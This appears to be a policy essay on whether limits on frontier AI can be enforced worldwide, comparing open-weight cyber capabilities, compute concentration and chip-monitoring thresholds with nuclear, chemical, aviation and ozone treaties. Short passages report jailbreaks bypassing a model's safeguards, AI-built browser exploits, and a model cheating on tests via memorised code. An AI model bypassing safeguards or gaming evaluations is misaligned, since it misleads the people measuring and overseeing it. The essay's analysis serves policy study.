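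The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to finish safety checks, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic tested the model on flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview, as Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference is small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3 was still well behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at building exploits, so the leading models had improved while the older ability spread.

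Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, which gives it a commercial reason to stress the danger. But the independent research group Epoch AI also found a short gap between GLM-5.3 and closed models on its index of cyber abilities (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

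The length of the buffer depends on which ability one measures. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight models the security company AISLE tested in April, including a small open model, found a flaw that Anthropic had publicised. There was no buffer for that ability, although AISLE had given the models the code containing the flaw, which removed much of the work of finding it.

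AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, trailed closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

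| Ability | Closed model | Open-weight model with a similar result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a publicised flaw in supplied code | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Models already available | None |
| Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Long attacks on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Under 7 months |
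| Building exploits for Chrome | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

GLM-5.3 still had difficulty with multi-stage attacks. It completed only three of 13 such scenarios in tests by the security company Irregular, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test, which involved finding flaws in open-source code, the model used memorised code in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so its scores may overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar software.

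Defenders made some use of the buffer. Fasano and colleagues reported that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw protects users only after someone has written a fix and their computers have installed it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the period between those last two steps, using fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet sent to users. With about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 worked out what the fixes repaired and built an attack that could read any file on a computer whose user merely opened a web page. The method worked against six recent Firefox releases. Publishing many fixes can therefore also help attackers until users receive the updates.

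### Defence also needs capable states

Even rich countries struggle to prepare in a few months. In June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Infighting in Washington was slowing preparations, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In October, researchers used AI to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Hacking attempts multiplied once the flaw became public, even though developers had quickly released a fix. The Netherlands, France, Denmark and Finland took some official websites offline, according to Fraternité's opinion piece *Le techno-utopisme de l'IA et les menaces apocalyptiques détournent l'attention*.

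A weaker state might not know which of its websites were vulnerable, or have anyone on duty who could shut them down. It may even find defence harder than complying with a ban. Somalia can comply with a ban on giant data centres by not building any, but it needs people to update its hospitals' computers and restore them after an attack. Most of the work of a ban falls on the few states able to break it, whereas every country that might be harmed has to work on its own resilience.

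Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this about the United States. They write that resilience takes far more people than non-proliferation, because legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to pass warnings to hospitals and small businesses. They don't think the federal government is known for doing such things well, which helps explain why officials are tempted to restrict a few AI companies instead. They argue that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which would also help with later technologies, and that if non-proliferation fails, the damage will be greater in a country that has prepared nothing else. This is a reasonable answer for a rich country with slow institutions, but it offers less to a government that lacks money and experts.

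Some defences can reach weak states without much help from their governments. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, it does so for all 200 million users, including those in countries with no cybersecurity agency. This is close to Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, under which one capable contributor can protect everyone. Vaccines could work similarly if the countries that made them shared them, but Indonesia doubted that those countries would, so it withheld its flu samples. Toner points out that local governments, companies and individuals can do useful work without waiting for an international agreement. A country that secures its own power grid is safer even if its neighbours do nothing.

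### Where recovery is possible

Deaths from an engineered pathogen can't be reversed, whereas a bank can refund a stolen deposit and a hospital can restore its records from a backup. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI supplies only part of what a biological attacker needs. The attacker must also have materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. But these measures are also a kind of containment, and a supplier in another country could undermine them by not screening its customers, just as a careless exporter can undermine nuclear controls.

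Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly and societies face several new threats within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to criminals with more powerful tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than humans. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, a speculative risk, by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero.

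The case for resilience is strongest for fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, because the tools are easy to copy, most victims can recover, and one company's fix can protect millions of people. It is weakest for nuclear weapons, because no society could absorb a large nuclear attack and the materials for a bomb are scarce enough for controls to help. Engineered pathogens combine the worst features of both, since the instructions are easy to copy and the deaths cannot be undone. Disease monitoring and stockpiled equipment could save many lives in an outbreak, but only after someone had released the pathogen.

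## How many countries have to comply

Preparing for a technology to spread is easier when few places can produce it, and that number varies greatly between technologies. A country's compliance matters if somebody could commit a serious breach there or obtain something there that makes a breach possible elsewhere. The number of countries that have to comply stays small if the technology needs an input that few people can make, outsiders can see the work from a distance, and the cost isn't falling.

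| | Nuclear weapons | Gene synthesis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Companies and machines that make long stretches of DNA | Advanced chips in very large numbers |
| Visibility | Large plants, though some are easy to hide | An ordinary laboratory | Huge data centres for the newest models, ordinary buildings later |
| Cost trend | Slow decline | From several dollars per DNA letter around 2000 to under ten cents | Falls severalfold each year for a fixed ability |
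| Countries that matter | A few dozen, mostly exporters | Those with DNA suppliers, and eventually all | A handful at first, then dozens, then all |

Fewer than 20 countries have ever run a plant to enrich uranium, but many more make parts for one, so more countries must refuse to sell them than could build a bomb. Enrichment plants are also easier to hide now that centrifuges have replaced an older process that needed enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity.

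Buyers of synthetic DNA can be in any country. In 2002, scientists in New York State announced that they had built live poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Many suppliers now check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, so compliance matters most in the countries where suppliers operate. If desktop machines become able to make long stretches of DNA reliably, compliance will also matter in every country with a buyer.

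Like a nuclear bomb, AI at first requires a scarce input, but that scarcity stops limiting who can build AI much sooner than it does for bombs. The number of countries that have to comply therefore depends on whether a limit applies to the newest abilities or to ones that are a few years old.

### Where the computing power is

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an AI diplomacy group, puts the European Union's share at about 5 per cent but gives no source.

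The American share is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts it at between 60 and 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent. The estimates by location and by owner use different data, so comparing them doesn't show that foreigners own half the chips in China.

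Far more countries have some suitable hardware. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a count by Oxford researchers, who found AI chips in public cloud data centres in 33 countries. In 24 of these, the chips were suitable for training models. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

The count covered only nine cloud companies, so it missed government machines and companies' private clusters. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that this method also records whether a type of chip is available in a place, but not how many there are. A country with one modest cluster therefore counts the same as the United States. Twenty-four is a reasonable minimum for the number of countries where somebody could train some kind of model, but it is much too high for the number where somebody could train a leading one. *The Rise of Sovereign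 AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, says only a handful of countries have the chips, data, talent and money for that. It also counts 21 national projects that were training smaller models from scratch in June 2026.

The host country has legal authority over the building that houses one of these data centres, and the owner's home country has legal authority over the company. The US government could require Amazon to apply the same checks in São Paulo as in Virginia, which would spare Brazil much of the work. That requirement would not cover locally owned data centres, and 21 national projects suggest that more governments want data centres of their own.

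### How fast the cost falls

Roodman and Bye estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has fallen 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do the same for 0.04 cents. The cost of a given score falls by about 66 per cent a quarter just after a model first reaches it, slowing to about 32 per cent a quarter two years later.

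Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell fivefold to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it estimated that better algorithms lowered prices about threefold a year.

These are costs of running a model, which matter most once a dangerous model is public. A limit on training depends instead on how much computation it takes to build a model of a given ability, which is harder to measure because companies often keep the figures secret. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that gives its author's own view, estimates that this computation falls about tenfold a year. The author is 80 per cent confident that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, and published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates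 a fall of about 60-fold a year for models that catch up with an ability already reached elsewhere. MIRI is also the institute where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty.

Much of the measured gain may come from better training data, including text written by stronger models, which lets latecomers build on the leaders' work. In one early example, a model kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability with 3 per cent of the computation. But some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. In one set of experiments, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If this pattern holds generally, people with few chips will gain less than the measured averages.

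Chips are also improving, and the computing power a dollar buys has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The same dashboard shows that the leading developers have increased the computation in their largest training runs fivefold a year since 2020. Falling costs could therefore make it harder to limit the fixed abilities that Toner described, but they will not necessarily allow outsiders to catch up with the leading developers.

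### The enforcement breaking point

As training gets cheaper, smaller groups of chips become dangerous, and an agreement has to cover them too. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked at what size enforcement fails. (A GPU is the type of chip that most AI developers use.) They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, and divide the problem into three parts:

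- *Preventing escape from the control regime.* Monitored chips must do nothing forbidden. Inspectors can use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work, and if doubts remain they can switch off the whole building.
- *Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition.* Every new chip must go from the factory to a monitored building.
- *Detecting hidden capacity.* Monitors must find the chips that people already own and have not declared.

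They call the size at which a policy stops working its enforcement breaking point, and they see no definite one for the first two tasks. Inspectors can monitor each chip individually, so lowering the limit makes their job more expensive but not impossible. Tracking new chips should also keep working as long as a few companies make them all. If dangerous training came to need only simple chips, somebody might build a secret factory, but the factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

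Searches for hidden chips fail when the sites are small enough. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test on satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity as it does.

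Paper records leave gaps too. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest could be traced with further work, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Some of the missing chips are probably in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total.

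Better algorithms and faster chips reduce the size of the site that a violator needs. New methods of training over slow connections could also let people spread the work across several small sites, or use ordinary consumer hardware, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Concealment lets larger sites escape detection. An owner who generates electricity on site never appears in the power company's records, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

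The methods also require different amounts of cooperation from the country being searched. Satellites require none, but surveillance aircraft need permission to enter the airspace, and electricity records have to come from the local power company. Satellites alone work poorly below 10,000 H100-equivalents, so searchers would need more help from local officials just as more countries became able to break the limit. A capable but hostile state could refuse to help, and a weak one might have no reliable records to share.

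Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight existing proposals and found that they focus more on preventing escape than on the other two tasks. Two include no measure for finding hidden chips. The proposals are therefore most detailed about the chips that owners have agreed to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that researchers should work mainly on detection, because progress there may be harder.

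Their figure of 10,000 is rough and rests on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites, as Scher and colleagues thought possible. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible, and laws or national pride could stop inspectors well before technical limits do.

### An illustration with one training run

The figures that follow are an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model that takes 10²⁷ calculations to train, the level at which two of the eight proposals would ban training altogether. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, about as fast as an H100, does useful work 40 per cent of the time. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs

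10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ calculations.

The training run therefore needs about 290,000 chips. If the computation needed for the same ability falls by a constant factor each year, the number of chips falls with it:

| Yearly fall in computation | Chips needed after 2 years | Chips needed after 4 years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 72,000 | 18,000 | Nearly 5 years |
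| Threefold | 32,000 | 3,600 | 3 years |
| Tenfold (Epoch AI essay's best guess) | 2,900 | 29 | 18 months |
| Fiftyfold | 120 | Fewer than one | 10 months |

The American and Chinese governments could together stop nearly everyone able to do a training run that uses 290,000 chips. According to Epoch AI, the five largest known AI data centres each have the computing power of more than 750,000 H100s. All five are in the United States, and they belong to SpaceXAI, Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s, only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest. China as a whole has enough chips for the run, but it would have to combine several sites or take longer.

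At the tenfold rate, 29,000 chips would be enough a year later. They would cost around $900 million at 2025 prices, which many cloud companies and wealthy governments could afford. Horinger would be more than large enough. At this stage, the two dozen or so countries with training hardware begin to matter.

After two years the run needs 2,900 chips, costing about $90 million. A medium-sized company, a national computing centre or the government of a fairly poor country could own them, and satellites would probably not find them. After four years it needs 29 chips. A start-up or a criminal group could buy them for less than $1 million and keep them in an office.

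The last two rows of the table should not be taken literally over four years. Costs tend to fall more slowly as an ability gets older, at least for running models, and a model that needs less than one chip to train is hardly plausible. At the threefold rate, training would still take 3,600 chips after four years, and their owners would probably be companies, universities and governments. The choice of rate affects when control becomes difficult much more than it affects the outcome. By the time the run is cheap, the leading developers will also have moved on to larger ones. If their training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would use 625 times as much computation after four years, and only a few countries could match them.

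A stricter limit needs near-universal compliance sooner, because fewer chips are enough to break it. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and by the same arithmetic, a run of that size takes only 290 chips today. Their draft therefore needs almost every country with a supply of AI chips to comply, even though two governments would run it. They accept this burden because a higher limit would let developers get closer to the systems that Scher and colleagues fear.

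These figures all concern training. If the developer keeps the model secure, compliance by two governments may be enough for about a year, and compliance by a few dozen may be enough for some time after that. If the model escapes, Bremmer and Suleyman are right that the rules would have to apply everywhere, but by then rules on training may achieve little.

### The A. Q. Khan network

The history of nuclear controls is a test of how many countries have to comply when a technology needs scarce parts. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was selling centrifuge technology to Iran by the late 1980s. In the late 1990s, he and his partners set out to supply Libya with a complete enrichment plant. They spread the work across countries so that no single supplier had to know what the work was for.

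| Country | Part in supplying Libya | Member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Designs and some complete machines | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Trading companies and transit through Dubai | No |
| Malaysia | Workshop that made centrifuge parts | No |
| Singapore | Metal for the Malaysian workshop | No |
| Turkey | Workshops that supplied electrical parts | Yes |
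| South Africa | Workshop that built other equipment for the plant | Yes |
| Switzerland | Engineers and equipment | Yes |
| Germany | Engineers and middlemen | Yes |

None of the eight was a failed state. Germany, Switzerland and Singapore had strong institutions by almost any measure. South Africa had independent courts, and Malaysia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had governments that could enforce most of their own decisions. Pakistan was the weakest of the group, but its nuclear programme, the part of its government that mattered most, was highly capable.

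Four of the eight countries belonged to the supplier group, so membership alone did not keep the network out. In those countries, the network placed orders that were hard to recognise as suspicious or relied on people who knew the rules well enough to avoid them. Elsewhere, the trade often broke no specific law. The United Arab Emirates had no general export control law until 2007, and Malaysia had none until 2010. The Malaysian company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

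Intelligence work and inspections, rather than the licensing systems, exposed the network. American and British intelligence agencies watched it for years, and Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who supervised the work in Malaysia, later said he had passed information to the CIA. In October 2003, the *BBC China* was carrying Malaysian parts from Dubai to Libya when its German owners agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the cargo. Libya, which was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, gave up its weapons programmes that December and handed over documents that helped investigators trace the suppliers. Inspectors in Iran had meanwhile found equipment that pointed to Pakistan. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The government pardoned him and did not let foreign investigators question him.

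A few capable governments were therefore enough to discover the network, but only after it had operated for more than a decade. Stopping it earlier would have taken better controls in at least eight countries, most of which had no prospect of building a bomb. That is still far fewer than all countries. The network also needed so many specialised parts that intelligence agencies had several chances to notice it.

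AI chips are easier to smuggle than a centrifuge plant because they arrive finished and a buyer can install them with ordinary expertise. Malaysia has again become a transit country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Malaysia's customs enforcement therefore matters whether or not the country can train a leading model.

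After Khan's confession, governments decided that controls agreed among a group of exporters covered too few countries. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliged every state to pass and enforce controls on weapons materials, whether or not it had any to sell.

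## Whether states fall short for lack of means or lack of will

Resolution 1540 applies to every member of the United Nations, so it can help explain why some governments carry out a rule and others do not. Each member must control weapons materials and make it a crime to help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution does not require sanctions or any other enforcement mechanism, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains. Another Stimson Center briefing calls it a "sweeping, unfunded nonproliferation mandate".

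By 2025, 185 states had reported at least once on how they were implementing Resolution 1540, and eight never had, according to the Security Council's 1540 Committee (2025). The United Nations counted 156 states that had named an official as a point of contact, but only 39 that had filed a voluntary action plan. These figures measure only paperwork, since a state can file a report without employing anyone who would recognise a centrifuge part.

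Governments that fall short often ask for help. The United Nations reported that Sierra Leone and South Korea were among those that stressed technical assistance at a Council meeting in 2025. But some developing countries resisted the resolution. According to a presentation published by the Washington think tank CSIS, critics saw it as a way for rich industrial countries to keep denying them technology. Others feared for their economies, but the available trade data show no loss of advanced-technology trade with the United States or Western Europe as a result of adopting export controls.

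If means matter more than will, export controls should be most common where governments are most effective, rather than where they fear the spread of weapons or want to please an ally that does. Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth found in *Complying by Denying* (2011) that capacity helped to explain which states had export controls. Such a comparison cannot fully separate means from will, because effective governments also tend to have valuable industries to protect and allies who ask for controls.

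Some states with money still neglect export controls. In *Correlating Countries’ Commitment to Non-Proliferation with their Level of Strategic Trade Control*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2022) used a ranking of 200 countries' trade controls that gives weight to enforcement as well as law. They observed that countries planning or building their first nuclear power plant often overlook the need for strong export controls. These countries can presumably afford a licensing office, since they can pay for a reactor.

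Powerful states can also weaken other states' will to act. Arnold and Salisbury argue in *Going it Alone* that patchy implementation of controls has led the United States to pursue smugglers in other countries under its own law. This can break up a network, but it gives the host government less reason to build its own controls.

### Chemical weapons laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to turn the ban into national law. The OPCW, which runs the treaty, checks for seven basic measures, including definitions, penalties, controls on chemicals and a national office in charge. Of the 193 members, 130 had laws covering all seven by July 2025, 36 had laws covering some, and 27 had no law or had not reported one, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

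At first glance, the regional differences seem to reflect states' means. All 23 members in Eastern Europe had complete laws, as did 90 per cent of the Western group, 68 per cent in Asia, 55 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 48 per cent in Africa. Australia and China had complete laws, Ghana had a partial one, and Somalia had none and had abandoned its earlier draft.

Individual countries fit this pattern less well. Kuwait and Iceland are rich but have only partial laws. Yemen has a complete law despite a decade of civil war, as does the Central African Republic, whose entry dates from 2014, when armed groups held much of the country. A state evidently needs much less capacity to pass a law than to apply it.

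Governments mostly give reasons other than money. The OPCW reports that some regard the law as a low priority, that elections bring in ministers who have never heard of the treaty, and that ministries fail to coordinate or lose track of the bill when staff leave. Only a few countries say they lack the expertise to draft it. Most of these governments could legislate and don't oppose the ban, but they treat other matters as more urgent, which may be reasonable for a country with little or no chemical industry.

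States that have neglected the issue need a different remedy from states that are too poor to act or refuse to. In July 2025 the OPCW brought officials and three members of parliament from the Marshall Islands to its headquarters to discuss their draft law. The OPCW also pairs experienced national offices with newer ones, such as India's with Kenya's. Only two states, the Philippines and Samoa, completed their legislation in the latest year, and at that rate the remaining 63 would need more than 30 years.

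Updating a law is slower still. In 2019 members agreed to add several chemicals, including the Novichok family of nerve agents, to the treaty's most restricted list. The change took effect in June 2020, but five years later only 82 members had brought it into national law or had laws that included it automatically. A list of dangerous AI abilities would need updating far more often.

The count relies on states' own reports, and only nine of the 27 members without a known law answered the latest request for information. The count is also a poor guide to how a government itself behaves. Russia has a complete law, yet Britain held the Russian state responsible for the 2018 Novichok attack in Salisbury.

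### What air safety auditors find

Aviation gives better evidence of what states actually do, because outsiders check. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN body, sends teams to examine how well each state supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic controllers. The auditors work from a list of questions, which had 790 in the edition used until 2025. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors.

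The questions cover eight parts of the job. One is whether the country has an adequate aviation law. Another is whether officials make sure that airlines and others fix the faults that inspectors find. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* compares the scores of 159 states in 2014 and 2024:

| Region | Aviation law, 2014 | Aviation law, 2024 | Fixing safety problems, 2014 | Fixing safety problems, 2024 |
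|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 79% | 85% | 69% | 70% |
| Middle East | 75% | 84% | 54% | 61% |
| Western and Central Africa | 68% | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| South America | 80% | 78% | 65% | 64% |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 80% | 75% | 64% | 57% |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 59% | 74% | 24% | 38% |
| Asia and Pacific | 70% | 69% | 56% | 57% |

Western and Central Africa now has aviation laws almost as good as Europe's, but scores about half as well at getting problems fixed. This gap is the clearest measurement in any of these fields of compliance that exists only on paper. Lack of means probably explains more of it than lack of will, since no government benefits from plane crashes. Reluctance may still play a part when an inspector would have to ground an airline the president favours.

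The gap is not permanent. Eastern and Southern Africa improved almost as much at fixing problems as at legislating. Worldwide, the largest gain between 2014 and 2024 was in qualified technical staff, where the average rose from 48.5 to 63.2 per cent, though it remains one of the weakest areas.

Individual countries have improved much faster. Oman rose from 60.47 per cent and 133rd place in 2020 to 95.95 per cent and fifth place, according to Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures*. Nigeria's overall score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent in April 2026, after officials traced the causes of each failing and agreed corrections with ICAO, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Nigeria's army was fighting insurgents in the north at the time. One well-run agency can meet an international standard even if the state around it is struggling,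 much as Russia can guard its warheads despite low general capacity. However, Nigeria and Oman both have oil revenue, and the poorest states may not be able to follow them.

Africa averaged 62.2 per cent in 2025, and only 37.7 per cent for fixing safety problems, according to *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026), a presentation by the African Civil Aviation Commission (AFCAC). Africa also had 7.86 accidents per million flights that year, against 1.32 worldwide, according to figures from the airline association IATA reported by BusinessDay. Weak supervision may contribute, but older aircraft and poorer runways also make accidents more likely.

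A state that cannot afford inspectors can get the same score as one that tells its inspectors to ignore violations. Some results are also years old, and ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that officials are considering an age limit. The programme carried out only 20 activities in 2025, which identified 2,862 failings, while states corrected 985. ICAO has also begun training its auditors to distinguish procedures that people use from those that exist only on paper.

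### The ozone treaty and the case for help

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that help can bring poor states up to a common standard. It is also the example that the optimists can most plausibly claim in the dispute between Chayes and Downs over why states comply. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled gases per person got a ten-year grace period before the limits applied to them. Rich countries eventually had to stop making CFCs for most purposes by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

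Developing countries needed money as well as time to build new factories. In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching. For example, if a refrigerator maker in Kenya needed new equipment to use a different coolant, the fund could cover the added cost. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's governing committee, and a decision needs a majority in each group. China and India stayed out of the treaty until governments agreed to the fund, and then both joined, so the money made countries more willing to take part as well as helping them buy equipment.

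The fund also pays for national ozone offices in more than 140 countries. Many have only one or two staff, who collect the data the treaty requires, draft import licences, and arrange training for customs officers and refrigerator repairers. These offices dealt directly with the reporting failures that Chayes and Chayes described. An office this small can cope because a country with no CFC factory mainly has to monitor its imports.

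The Montreal Protocol also barred members from trading CFCs with countries that had not joined, and later restrictions covered products containing the gases. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers, and the loss grew as more countries joined. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. Its members have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls.

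Because the grace period, the money and the trade limits all operated together, nobody can say how much each contributed. Substitutes made all three easier. Makers of spray cans could switch to cheap hydrocarbons, and electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or stop cleaning them at all. A small number of chemical companies produced most of the world's CFCs and could expect to earn more from patented replacements than from an old product anyone could copy. A government that signed was asking its citizens only to buy a different kind of refrigerator. The fund could therefore work out the cost of compliance and pay it. Nobody could do the same for a country that gave up a lead in military AI, because nothing could safely replace that lead.

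### CFC-11 from eastern China

The treaty's most serious known breach came from a country with ample means. It involved CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. In 1999 China agreed to close its CFC factories in return for $150 million from the Multilateral Fund, and worldwide production was supposed to end by 2010. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere should then have fallen steadily, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the fall had slowed since 2012, which meant somebody was releasing more of it.

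Rigby and colleagues (2019, *Nature*) traced much of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions, and the researchers ran weather models backwards to work out where the air had been. Eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide increase. The source of the rest remained uncertain, partly because many industrial regions had no station near enough to detect emissions.

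Foam makers told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the permitted alternatives. A treaty can therefore leave some firms with a reason to cheat even when there are good substitutes for the substance it bans.

After the findings became public, Chinese authorities inspected foam companies, closed illegal production sites and set up more laboratories to test for the gas. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their pre-2013 level, as Park and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021. This speed suggests that the state could have stopped the trade earlier if it had made doing so a priority. It does not show that Beijing approved of the breach. The central government may not have known about it, and local officials had little reason to look for violations at firms that provided jobs. In a large country,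 the central government can be willing to comply with an agreement even when some local officials are not.

More money would have done little here, since the fund had already paid for the factories to close. Evidence from instruments outside the country worked because the government was strong enough to act on it. In a state with no control of its territory, the same measurements would have detected the gas, but the government could not have stopped it.

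### Laboratories and rules made for rich countries

A state can also fall short because a rule depends on institutions the state does not have. High-containment laboratories confine dangerous germs with sealed rooms, filtered air and, at the top level, full protective suits. The virologist Thomas Ksiazek told the National Academies workshop that American laboratories cleared for the most dangerous agents spend almost a third of their budgets on security. Many poor countries could not afford to build or run such a laboratory.

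Countries without good laboratories could in principle send samples abroad, but safety restrictions obstruct that as well. Ksiazek said that reference laboratories now find it almost impossible to get licences to exchange pathogens across borders. After a US Army laboratory mistakenly sent out live anthrax, FedEx stopped carrying samples of the most dangerous agents through its regular service, leaving special deliveries that cost many times more. These restrictions make sense where a good laboratory is nearby, but elsewhere a health ministry with a suspicious cluster of deaths may have no lawful and affordable way to find out what is killing people.

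During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, American scientists set up a field laboratory in Bo, Sierra Leone, that processed more than 12,000 specimens from across the country. It was below the two highest containment levels. Ksiazek saw little point in building an elaborate barrier to keep a virus inside a laboratory when infectious patients were twenty paces away. Diagnostic laboratories also need less protection than research centres that grow or alter the virus, because they usually inactivate their samples and do not keep large stocks.

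Expensive buildings do not prevent the most common accidents either. In 2016, Canada recorded 100 laboratory workers exposed to germs or toxins. Failure to follow procedures caused 72 per cent of the incidents, and faulty equipment caused 17 per cent. A country with little money might gain more safety from a year of training than from an air filter. One participant warned that politicians may still prefer the grandest laboratory out of national pride.

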